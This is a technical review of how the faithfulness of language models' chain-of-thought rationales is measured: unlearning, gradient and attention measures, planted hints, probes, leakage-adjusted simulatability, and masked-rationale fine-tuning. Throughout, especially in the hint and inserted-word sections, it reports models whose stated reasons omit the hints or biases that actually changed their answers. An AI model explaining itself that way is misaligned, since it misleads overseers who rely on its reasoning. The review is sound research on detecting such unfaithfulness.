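The unlearning study covered four models of up to 8 billion parameters and five datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of Llama-3-8B's rationales, while inserting mistakes changed it for 16.2%. The study treats the unlearning score as a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model might have several ways to reach an answer and lose only one of them.

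That would be right only if the answers changed because the model unlearned that particular sentence. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two controls, in which the model unlearned either an unrelated sentence of similar length or the original sentence with its words shuffled. The table gives the percentage of rationales for which the answer changed, averaged over four datasets.

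| Llama-3 model | Real sentence | Unrelated sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| 8 billion | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 70 billion | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, more than half of the score remained when the unlearned sentence had nothing to do with the question. For example, when asked which object refracts light, the model changed its answer after unlearning "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally." For the 70-billion-parameter model, the real sentences scored barely higher than the unrelated controls, and on one dataset they scored lower (25.0% compared with 29.7%).

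The scoring rule probably contributes to this. It counts a rationale as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so a longer rationale has more chances of an accidental change. If unlearning an unrelated sentence changed the answer 5% of the time, independently for each sentence, a rationale of six such sentences would be counted as faithful with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the real score and the control scores rise with the number of sentences. They doubt that subtracting a control score fully isolates a sentence's effect, since a model might, for example, recover the meaning from shuffled words.

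Even a perfect version of this test would be a poor way to evaluate masked training. Tutek and colleagues include only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. This excludes the questions where writing the rationale changed the answer. A model that ignores what it writes can also score highly, as long as its direct answers rest on the facts stated in its rationales. The test measures whether the stated reasons are among those the model would use anyway, which is different from causal faithfulness.

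Sentences that score highly on this test don't necessarily look important to people. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well single sentences supported the model's answer, and the ratings correlated with the unlearning scores at only 0.15.

### Measures based on attention and gradients

Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties that don't require a new test for each task. A rationale is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds no information about the answer once the rationale is known, and necessary if changing the rationale changes the answer.

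Let p(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y after reading the question x and the rationale z. This probability becomes p_z(y) when attention from the answer to the question is blocked, so that the answer can attend only to the rationale. It becomes p_x(y) when attention from the answer to the rationale is blocked instead. A separate reference model gives q(y), its probability for answer y given the rationale. Finally, g_t measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in token t. It is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input.

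| Measure | Property | Formula | More faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Sufficiency | −Σ q(y) log q(y) | lower |
| KL-DE | Completeness | Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_z(y)] | lower |
| KL-Nec | Necessity | Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_x(y)] | higher |
| Grad-DE | Completeness | g_t summed over the question / g_t summed over all tokens | lower |
| Grad-Nec | Necessity | g_t summed over the rationale / g_t summed over all tokens | higher |

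KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. DE is the direct effect, the influence of the question on the answer that bypasses the rationale.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels for the item about the stick and gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90. Blocking the question lowers that probability to 0.60, while blocking the rationale lowers it only to 0.85. KL-DE is then 0.9 log (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and KL-Nec is about 0.01, so this model answers mostly from the question.

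Jia and colleagues checked the measures against a test with hints planted in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only the questions where adding a hint changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether the rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. The rationale did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and both gradient measures. On KL-Nec, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B scored as more faithful, contradicting the hint test, and the difference was statistically significant.

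This validation is weak because it ranks only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The judges also looked at whether the rationale named the hint, which is explanatory faithfulness, whereas KL-Nec is meant to measure whether the answer depends on the rationale. The choice of questions may explain part of KL-Nec's failure. The hint had changed the answer on every question, and blocking the rationale leaves the hint visible, so p_x(y) could stay close to p(y) even for a model that normally relies on its rationale.

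KL-DE can be unreliable when a model is confident. Jia and colleagues found that in a model they trained to repair code, KL-DE depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but didn't rise or fall steadily with certainty. If the model is almost certain, KL-DE is roughly −log p_z(y) for the answer it gives. That is about 0.1 if p_z(y) is 0.9, but 6.9 if it is 0.001, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Mendi and Bent had a related problem with measures of how much each reasoning step raises the answer's probability. Their model's decision had a probability near one whether the reasoning was present, missing or corrupted, so these measures showed no contribution from any step.

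The gradient measures are more stable, possibly because they divide one sum of gradients by another. For a two-way choice with a one-token answer, every g_t contains the factor 1 − p(y), which cancels in the division. But the sums run over tokens, so a longer rationale may get a larger share just for its length. The gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to a token's embedding, which may poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole sentence. Jia and colleagues call all their measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

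Blocking the answer's attention to the question still lets the rationale's positions attend to the question. A hint can then reach the answer through their hidden states, and KL-DE can be low even if the text never mentions the hint. A low KL-DE therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader would find everything important in the rationale.

In their arithmetic experiments, Jia and colleagues also intervened more directly by changing the value of a hint, once in the question and once in the rationale, and measuring how far each change moved the answer probabilities. If k_x is the effect of changing the question and k_z the effect of changing the rationale, the score is (k_z − k_x) / (k_z + k_x). It runs from −1, when only the question matters, to +1, when only the rationale does. This is a good way to compare the two effects, but it works only when the rationale repeats the hint.

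### Planted hints and inserted words

Researchers usually start a test of whether a model's explanations are faithful by introducing a known influence on its answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues, planted a bias in the worked examples before a question. As Lanham and colleagues summarise it, the models gave answers that fitted the bias, but their rationales gave other reasons and never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put hints into questions for newer models trained to reason at length. The usual score is the percentage of rationales that acknowledge the hint, counting only cases where it changed the answer.

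Measured faithfulness depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the arithmetic experiments, Jia and colleagues report the percentage of rationales that contain the hint's value. The hints took the form "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, and 75% of them were correct. When a hint is correct, a rationale that simply works out the right answer contains the same number, so this score can rise without the model acknowledging the professor's guess.

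In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editing model to find word insertions that change a model's answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the inserted words. In one item from e-SNLI, the premise described a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". After the editor changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

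Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5-base, a small model by current standards. One version was trained on e-SNLI to answer and explain together. The editor's insertions changed its answer in 56.7% of items, and the explanation left out the inserted word in 46.1% of those. Random adjectives and adverbs changed fewer answers (38.9%), but explanations omitted them more often (60.4%). The score therefore depends on which words the test inserts. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. The researchers acknowledge this but say the explanation should still mention the word.

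Their second test turns the reasons stated in an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, the model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered "entailment", so its stated reasons were not enough to produce its original answer. On e-SNLI, they could build such inputs for fewer than half of the items, using templates that fit most of the dataset's explanations. Longer and less formulaic rationales, like those of current models, would be harder to convert.

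### How strong an influence is, and what an observer can predict

A rationale that repeats the whole question would pass the inserted-word test every time. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), by Siegel and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how far each inserted word shifts the answer probabilities and correlating the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the word. This also takes into account insertions that don't change the answer. Suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.6, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.01. An explanation method gets a correlation of 0.96 if it mentions only the two words with the largest shifts, and −0.96 if it mentions only the other two. If it mentions all four, the correlation is undefined because the mentions don't vary.

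Another approach measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers. An observer, which may be another language model, reads the explanation for one question and predicts what the model will answer to related questions. The score is how much more accurate those predictions are with the explanation than without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) bases its argument on such a test. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, an older, related measure, corrects for explanations that reveal the answer.

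This test is close to what people want from an explanation. If a rationale about Jordan cites the word "secretly", an observer can predict that the answer will change without that word. But an explanation can also teach the observer how to solve the problem. If the model usually answers correctly, this will improve the observer's predictions even if the model solved the problem another way. Related questions on which the model makes unusual mistakes are therefore more informative than questions it gets right.

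A model that ignores its rationale can still score high on all these tests, as long as it correctly describes what influenced its answer.

### Reading the hidden states

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier, to test whether a model's hidden states predict its answer before it has written any reasons. Mendi and Bent used probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would speak or stay silent, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, hardly better than a classifier that used only the words of the conversation (0.631). The score stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In the version trained only on decisions, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything.

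That looks like a model that decides while it reasons, compared with one that decides at once. Mendi and Bent are cautious about using probes as evidence for this. They don't rely on accuracy because only about 13% of the moments called for speaking, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time. Probes trained on shortened conversations did little better than chance on complete ones, and complete conversations showed a modest sign of the decision before reasoning began.

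The probe's position matters most when measuring faithfulness. Mendi and Bent also trained probes to predict the kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. They looked at cases where the base model stated a different kind of reason from the one in the dataset. At the end of the reasoning, the probe matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the dataset's in 20.2%. Before the reasoning, the figures were 25.8% and 34.8%. A probe at the end may detect what the model has just written, so its agreement with the rationale is poor evidence that the reason existed beforehand. The labels were also unreliable, since two people who sorted 120 rationales by kind of reason agreed on only 38.3%.

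A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe could predict the answer of a model trained with rationales masked from the loss, before the model writes its rationale. The model might be ignoring what it writes, or it might have a first guess that the rationale could still overturn. Only an intervention on the rationale can distinguish these two cases.

### When tests disagree

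The table gives the scores each test should produce for three models trained with the rationale masked. These predictions are based on how the tests work, and no study has checked them on such models.

| Test | Model ignores its rationale | Model uses a complete rationale | Model uses an incomplete rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by truncation or an inserted mistake | few, apart from format effects | many | many |
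| Changes with filler minus changes with truncation | near zero | positive | positive |
| CC-SHAP | can be high | high | can be high |
| Answers changed by unlearning, minus a control | high if direct answers use the stated facts | same | same |
| Entropy under a reference model | low if the text points to the answer | low | low if the text points to the answer |
| KL-DE and Grad-DE | high | low | low if the missing factor acts through the rationale |
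| KL-Nec and Grad-Nec | low | high | high |
| Planted hints and inserted words: how often the rationale mentions them | can be high | high | low |
| Same answer from the stated reasons alone | can be high | high | often low |
| Correlation between influence and mention | can be high | high | low |
| Observer's improvement | can be high | high | low where the missing factor changes |
| Decision predictable before the rationale | yes | usually less so | usually less so |

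Training can raise one faithfulness score and lower another because the tests measure different things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a hint that changes its answer. Before training, 80 of its rationales acknowledge the hint, but the model answers directly from the question, so replacing the rationale changes only 10 answers. Masked training then teaches the model to answer from its rationales, and replacing them changes 70 answers. If changes in the shared weights also reduce the number of rationales that mention the hint to 30, scores on truncation and filler tests will rise while scores on hint tests fall.

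Existing results contain similar reversals. Atanasova and colleagues compared two systems on ComVE, a dataset where the task is to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense. One system was a single model that answered and then explained. The other used one model to write an explanation for each possible answer and a second model to choose the answer whose explanation supported it best. When the researchers inserted words into the inputs, they exposed unfaithful explanations in 42.9% of items for the single model and 51.9% for the separate models, so the single model looked more faithful. When they built new inputs from the explanations, the order reversed, with rates of 40.3% for the single model and 28.5% for the separate models.

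Two tests that both target the reasons behind an answer can also rank models differently. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, Tutek and colleagues found that inserted mistakes changed 49.7% of answers from Phi-3 and 30.2% from Mistral-7B, while unlearning changed 22.2% for Phi-3 and 48.2% for Mistral-7B. Phi-3 therefore depends on its reasons more than Mistral-7B does by the first test, but less by the second. There are no controls for unlearning on these two models, so it is unclear how much of this reversal, if any, comes from the reasons.

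## Training on human-written rationales

The usual alternative to masking a human-written rationale is to train the model to reproduce it. Most tests of this practice date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are very small by current standards. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments for faithfulness have gaps that don't depend on model size.

### How the rationale enters the loss

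In the predict-then-explain model of Camburu and colleagues, one part of the network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, from which a classifier chooses the label and a decoder writes the explanation. The decoder also receives a label as its first word. During training this is the correct label, and at test time it is the classifier's choice. The explanation's loss is much larger than the label's loss because it has a term for every word, so Camburu and colleagues introduced the weight α to compensate.

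Weighting the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α only partly offsets the difference in their sizes. The model's explanations had a perplexity of 10.58 on the test set, or an average loss of about 2.4 per word. At the chosen setting of α = 0.6, a ten-word explanation therefore adds about 0.4 × 23.6 = 9.4 to the total loss, while a label with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13.

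They chose α for label accuracy on the validation set. On the test set, the model got 83.96% of labels right, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations, so adding explanations barely reduced accuracy. Among the first 100 test items, the model got 80 labels right, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. BLEU, a score based on phrases that a text shares with a reference, did not reflect this problem. The model scored 22.40, close to the 22.51 for human explanations compared with each other.

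For the explain-then-predict version, Camburu and colleagues trained one network only to write explanations and another to choose a label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. Adding attention over the two sentences brought these figures to 81.71% and 64.27%. They concluded that a correct label from this system is more likely to have the right reasons behind it. The label does depend on the explanation, since the second network receives no other input. But the explanations may be better because the researchers selected this version for how well it predicted human explanations, and the earlier one for label accuracy.

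Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, fine-tuned T5 to write the label and the explanation as a single text. The model has no separate parts for the two, and it is trained with the ordinary next-token loss, without a weight to balance them. When the input is "explain sentiment" followed by a film review, the target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is just "negative", so the same training set can include examples that have no explanation.

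Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* that when a model is trained on the label and explanation together, every token has the same weight by default. In e-SNLI, the label averages 2.0 tokens and the explanation 16.8, so the label supplies about 11% of the loss terms. They gave each label token a weight of 0.8 and each explanation token 0.2, which raises the label's share of the total weight to about 32%. For ECQA, a commonsense dataset with shorter explanations, they used 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the label's share about 54%. They chose these weights based on validation scores and the average length of the explanations. "Joint supervision" can therefore mean very different balances between label and explanation, and a comparison with masking should state which balance it uses.

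The loss also rewards the model for copying bad explanations. Narang and colleagues found a CoS-E question about what a girl thought boys had. The answer was "cooties", but the human explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". In the second version of CoS-E, about 20% of the explanations are duplicates that have nothing to do with their questions.

Narang and colleagues judged the explanations by asking five crowd workers per item whether the explanation supported the label. This measures plausibility, and they didn't claim it measured more. They also warned that their model might make up reasonable-sounding explanations.

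### Explanations that contradict each other

A model that contradicts itself may be making up its explanations. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, built a method that searches for inputs that make a model contradict itself. In their example, a model writes "Because there is a dog in the image" and, about the same image, "Because there is no dog in the image". The search is difficult partly because it has to find an input that makes the model write one particular sentence in full. They applied the method to a natural language inference model that explains its labels, and found a significant number of contradictory explanations.

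Contradictory explanations show that something is wrong, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* notes that neither explanation need be unfaithful. If a model bases one answer on there being a dog and another on there being none, explanations that give those reasons are accurate reports of bad decisions. A model could also give perfectly consistent explanations that have nothing to do with its answers.

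### Why pipelines did badly

A pipeline seems to avoid the problem of unfaithful rationales, because its second model sees only the rationale and cannot base its answer on anything else. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether this works for tasks that need reasoning or background knowledge. They compared a pipeline of two T5-Base models with a single T5-Base model that writes the label and then the rationale.

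To see how clearly each system's rationales pointed to the correct answer, they reused the T5 classifier trained to predict labels from human rationales alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Human rationales | Single model's rationales | Pipeline's rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 90.52 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E, first version | 84.84 | 62.00 | 53.47 |
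| CoS-E, second version | 68.63 | 53.15 | 45.45 |

The pipeline's first model never receives a label, even in training, so it has to infer an answer implicitly before it can generate a rationale for one. If that answer is wrong, the second model can't check the rationale against the question, because it doesn't receive the question.

Even good rationales are often hard to understand without the question. A reader given only the hamburger rationale and a list of choices would have to guess the question. Giving a classifier the question as well as the rationale raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the second version of CoS-E, 5.58 on the first, and only 1.05 on e-SNLI. The gain on e-SNLI was probably small because its annotators were told to write explanations that made sense on their own.

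Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines are poorly suited to such tasks, which seems right as far as accuracy is concerned. But the comparison uses the correct label, so a more accurate model will tend to get a better score for its rationales, regardless of what its answers are based on. The pipeline also keeps its one real advantage, that it has to derive its answer from the rationale.

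Neither system's rationales improved a classifier's accuracy. Compared with giving the classifier the question alone, adding human rationales raised accuracy by 7.77 to 21.26 percentage points, while adding the single model's rationales lowered it by 0.86 to 6.21 points and adding the pipeline's lowered it by 1.63 to 12.77 points.

### Labels and rationales that go together

Since the single model performed better, Wiegreffe and colleagues used two tests to check whether its labels and rationales are at least related. They describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

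The robustness test added random noise to the numbers that represent the question's tokens. If either the answer or the rationale broke down at a much lower noise level than the other, the two could hardly come from closely linked processes. On the first version of CoS-E, both broke down at about the same level. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible rationale when the noise had a variance of 15. At 20, it failed to give an answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 25, it wrote mostly quotation marks. Results on the other datasets were similar.

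However, noise that stops a model from writing English is crude, because it would probably ruin any two outputs that depend on the same reading of the question, even if neither influences the other.

In the other test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the words of the question that most affected the label, removed the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model on what was left. This damaged the rationales more than removing random words did. Removing the words that most affected the rationale also damaged the labels more than random removal did. The same words therefore tend to matter for both outputs but, as with CC-SHAP, this could occur without any link between the outputs. Running the test on two separately trained networks, one that answers and one that explains, would show how much agreement arises without a link.

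A simpler reason why neither test can establish causal faithfulness is that the T5 model passes both, even though it writes its label first and the label therefore cannot depend on the rationale. Imitating human rationales can evidently produce text that is plausible and closely associated with the label even when the label doesn't depend on it.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Their observer was another T5-Base model, trained on the first model's answers. An explanation can pass this test just by giving the answer away. For example, "The answer is contradiction" explains nothing but would allow perfect prediction.

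They could not simply discard explanations that leak the answer in this way. By their estimate, human explanations leak it about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. They sorted explanations into two groups instead, according to whether the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. For each item, let s(x,e) be 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the question and the explanation, and 0 if not. Let s(x) be the same for the question alone. The score is then

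LAS = ½ × [average of s(x,e) − s(x) over leaking explanations + average of s(x,e) − s(x) over the rest]

Suppose that 970 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer. In that group, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 90% to 100%. In the other group of 30, they lower it from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy improves by 9.1 percentage points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. The score is negative because the explanations that don't leak the answer mislead the observer. Since the 30 items count as much as the 970, scores can be very unstable when nearly all explanations leak.

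Hase and colleagues compared four ways of training T5-Base on human explanations. The table gives their scores in percentage points.

| Set-up | Explanation written from | Answer chosen from | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, separate outputs | question | question | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| One model, answer first | question and chosen answer | question | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Two models, explanation first | question | question and explanation | 0.55 | 3.76 |
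| Two models, an explanation for each option | question and each option | question and all the explanations | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| Human explanations | question and correct answer | not applicable | 4.31 | 14.73 |

Explanations written for a given answer scored higher than those written without one, whether the set-up used one model or two. This is unsurprising, since a writer who knows the answer can argue for it, and it doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful. In the highest-scoring set-up, one model writes an explanation for every option, and a second model chooses among them. The second model also sees the question, so it could ignore the explanations.

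The result in the first row may be the most informative for joint supervision. That model used the same weights to answer and to explain, and its loss counted both tasks equally, a balance the researchers chose by tuning for accuracy. A one-word prefix on the question selected the task, so the model produced each output without seeing the other. The explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer. Scores were negative in all three training runs on both datasets, though they varied widely, from −15.83 to −4.66 on e-SNLI. When the model could see the answer while explaining, the e-SNLI scores were between 2.12 and 4.34. This suggests that a joint loss on shared weights does little by itself to connect an explanation to an answer, and that much of the association appears only because one text is written after the other.

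The rationale loss did not improve accuracy either. Hase and colleagues trained on a tenth of the e-SNLI data and got test accuracies of 88.14% with labels alone, 88.44% with separate outputs and 87.98% with the answer first. None of the differences among their four set-ups and the label-only model was statistically significant.

The scores also depend on the observer. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5 as the observer, the score of human explanations on e-SNLI dropped from 4.31 to −1.09. Three of the researchers then acted as the observer for 600 items. Their judgments largely matched T5's on which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53), but less so on whether an explanation helped (0.29).

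Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations barely correlated with the leakage-adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, so training or selecting models on such ratings would reward explanations for revealing it.

Hase and colleagues tried training against this directly by rewarding explanations that helped the observer and penalising leakage. With their more stable training method, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant. On e-SNLI, the score of the model with separate outputs rose from −15.83 to −10.08, so its explanations still hindered the observer more than they helped.

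### Masking the label

Veerubhotla and colleagues tried to strengthen the tie between label and explanation with a method they call masked label regularisation. It hides the label from the model's input but masks nothing in the loss, so the rationale's tokens still contribute to training.

They had only 100 labelled and explained examples per class, plus many unlabelled ones. They trained one T5 model to predict labels and a second to explain a given label, used both to annotate the unlabelled examples, and trained a final model on the result. The regulariser applies to the explaining model. Besides the usual loss on the explanation, training replaces the label with blank tokens and pushes the model to be as uncertain as possible about what to write. With e for the explanation, x for the question and y for the label, the loss is

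−log p(e|x,y) − λ H(e|x)

Here H is the entropy of the model's predictions when the label is blank, and λ is 0.0001. For the item about the stick, when the label is "contradiction", the model should write that holding a stick means not being empty-handed. If the label is blank, its predictions should be spread across many possible words.

This makes the explanation depend on the label. Veerubhotla and colleagues count that as faithfulness because they want an explanation to take the label into account. But a model could meet this requirement by learning one style of argument for each label, and the formula doesn't account for why the label was chosen. The method also can't produce causal faithfulness, because the label comes before the explanation in their final model.

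Their approach helped when labelled data was scarce. Compared with training on the few labelled examples alone, it raised average accuracy over three datasets from 63.54% to 69.27% and BLEU from 15.57 to 20.71, though neither metric measures faithfulness.

### Fine-tuning models that already reason

Current chat models can write a chain of thought before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can also damage an existing link between reasoning and answer. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) looked for this damage in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned each model on medical exam questions (MedQA), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) or mathematics problems (GSM8K), then asked it to reason step by step.

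For MedQA and CosmosQA, the training responses contained only the answer, so training was label-only. For GSM8K, the responses also contained the dataset's worked solutions, and the loss covered both the solutions and the answers. Lobo and colleagues added the solutions because training on answers alone had failed to improve accuracy. They don't specify whether the question's tokens also counted towards the loss.

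They adapted Lanham and colleagues' truncation, filler and rewording tests, changing the reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. An unchanged answer counts against faithfulness in the truncation and filler tests, but for it in the rewording test.

On average, Llama's explanations became less faithful on all three tests after fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA. The result held when Lobo and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, although GPT-4's answers had seldom depended on the later steps of its reasoning even before fine-tuning. The overall decline the paper reports therefore comes mostly from the smallest model.

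One example shows what may have happened to Llama. The model had to choose a diagnosis for a contact-lens wearer with a painful eye and blurry vision. After fine-tuning on CosmosQA, it wrote ten steps that all repeated, with slight variations, that the symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention, then answered "herpes zoster keratitis". Cutting such a text in half removes nothing of value, so a low score is correct, but the reasoning had become empty as well as unfaithful. The original model gave a much richer argument for herpes simplex keratitis, but it also answered "herpes zoster keratitis".

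Llama models trained on GSM8K, with reasoning steps in the loss, degraded less than those trained on MedQA. The comparison can't show that the reasoning steps made the difference, because the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, and Llama's learning rate was 0.000005 on GSM8K, a twentieth of the 0.0001 used on MedQA. The lower rate would be expected to change the model less, whichever tokens the loss covered.

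Fine-tuning doesn't always lower these scores. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to improve on one faithfulness test at a time. On 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a science dataset, supervised fine-tuning for the truncation test raised the truncation score by 0.050 and the filler score by 0.062, and lowered the rewording score by 0.015. These changes are small, but they make it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the decline in Llama-3-8B. The answer-only responses, the choice of datasets and the size of the updates are more likely causes.

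## Fine-tuning with the rationale masked

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on answers alone, so the model saw no reasoning during fine-tuning. Masked-rationale training keeps the reasoning in the context and removes only its loss. Mendi and Bent's experiment comes closest to directly testing how this affects faithfulness, but it measured only how well the trained model made decisions and how often it still reasoned, not whether the reasoning was faithful.

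### Learning when to speak

The data come from about 16,000 synthetic group conversations, with about 173,000 points where an assistant could speak or stay silent. The speakers leave gaps that an assistant could fill, such as an uncorrected factual error or an undefined concept. At each point, the model reads the conversation so far and outputs one symbol for speaking or another for silence. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B first writes a chain of thought, for example that the group has accepted a wrong deadline and someone should correct it. In direct mode, it outputs the symbol immediately.

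Mendi and Bent trained one copy of the model with its own reasoning in the context but masked from the loss. They kept only reasoning that had led to correct decisions. They trained another copy in direct mode, with no reasoning in the context.

The loss covers only the decision in both versions, so the experiment compares masked-rationale training with label-only training. It does not include a third version trained on the reasoning tokens as well. The two versions also differ in learning rate (0.00005 for masked training and 0.0001 for decisions only), number of passes through the data (four and two) and batch size.

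The score is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a model's "speak" decisions that were right with the share of speaking moments it identified. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same calculation for silence, so that the rarer decision counts as much as the common one. Mendi and Bent repeated the masked training with three mixtures of data, in which 13% (about the share in the full dataset), 38% or 50% of the examples called for speaking.

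| Training | Mode when tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | direct | 0.096 |
| None | reasoning | 0.536 |
| Decisions only | direct | 0.620 |
| Decisions only | reasoning | 0.367 |
| Masked, 13% speaking | reasoning | 0.455 |
| Masked, 38% speaking | reasoning | 0.372 |
| Masked, 50% speaking | reasoning | 0.357 |

After masked training with each mixture, the model still wrote a complete chain of thought for about 99% of test items, compared with nearly 100% before training. This is expected, since the loss had no term for the reasoning.

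Masked training did not improve the model's decisions, and the scores fell. Mendi and Bent describe performance as stable when the training mixture matches the real frequency of speaking, but their figures show a drop from 0.536 to 0.455 in that case. The drop may be partly noise, because they give a single score per mixture with no margin of error, and the error rates they report fit a test set of 400 moments, only 38 of which called for speaking. On such a set, a model that never spoke would score 0.475, slightly higher than the model scored after masked training.

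### What happened to the model trained only on decisions

Training on decisions alone produced the best direct classifier, which missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken. The untrained model in reasoning mode missed 57.9%. But when Mendi and Bent switched the trained classifier back to reasoning mode, it scored 0.367, well below the untrained model's 0.536. When they tried to restore the reasoning by prompting for it or by writing the start of it for the model, performance dropped further.

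They conclude that decision-only training suppresses reasoning. That may well be right, but they don't report how often the model trained this way still wrote a chain of thought, so their only evidence is its score. The score is ambiguous because masked training with the 38% and 50% mixtures produced almost the same one (0.372 and 0.357), while about 99% of responses still contained reasoning. The classifier also scored oddly far below 0.620 in reasoning mode. If it had skipped the reasoning and answered as trained, its score should have been closer to that.

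Mendi and Bent also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on decisions alone. It scored 0.713 in direct mode and 0.562 in reasoning mode, which they count as the same kind of degradation. But the untrained Qwen3-30B scored only 0.494 in reasoning mode, on a smaller test set. If the two reasoning-mode scores are comparable, decision-only training improved this model's performance in that mode.

The difference in how often the models reason is suggestive, but only one of the rates was measured, and the other was inferred from a score. The difference is consistent with the damage that Lobo and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B after training on answers without rationales.

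### Why the filter left little to learn

The filter that kept only successful reasoning explains much of the failure to improve, because it removed the examples the model most needed to learn from. The untrained model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken and spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have been silent. If it did about as well on the training conversations, the filter removed more than half of the speaking examples and less than a quarter of the silent ones.

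Mendi and Bent make the same point about their training data, which consist of cases the model already handled correctly.

The model was also nearly certain of its decision when its reasoning had already led to the right one, so there was very little loss to reduce.

That makes the fall in the scores harder to explain. Mendi and Bent attribute it to a shift in the model's threshold for speaking. A model trained on conversations where half the moments call for speaking will learn to speak more readily, and will then interrupt too often when only 13% do. To check this, they measured how well the model ranks speaking moments above silent ones, regardless of its threshold, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.637 before training and 0.66 after training on the 50% mixture, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.74. So the model probably didn't lose its ability to tell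 the moments apart, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate change in either direction. They didn't measure this for the other two mixtures, including the matched one, where a change in how often moments call for speaking can't explain the fall.

Masked training had a similar result on another model, Nemotron-3-Nano. When 52% of the training examples called for speaking, macro-F1 fell from 0.420 for the untrained model to 0.26, while the model still reasoned in about 99% of cases.

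### Does the decision still follow the reasoning?

A shift in the threshold could have happened in two ways, with opposite implications for causal faithfulness. The model might have written more rationales that favored speaking, and then followed them. Or it might have written the same rationales but become more likely to speak after any of them, including those that favored silence. In the second case, a user would read that the group was doing fine without help, and the assistant would then interrupt.

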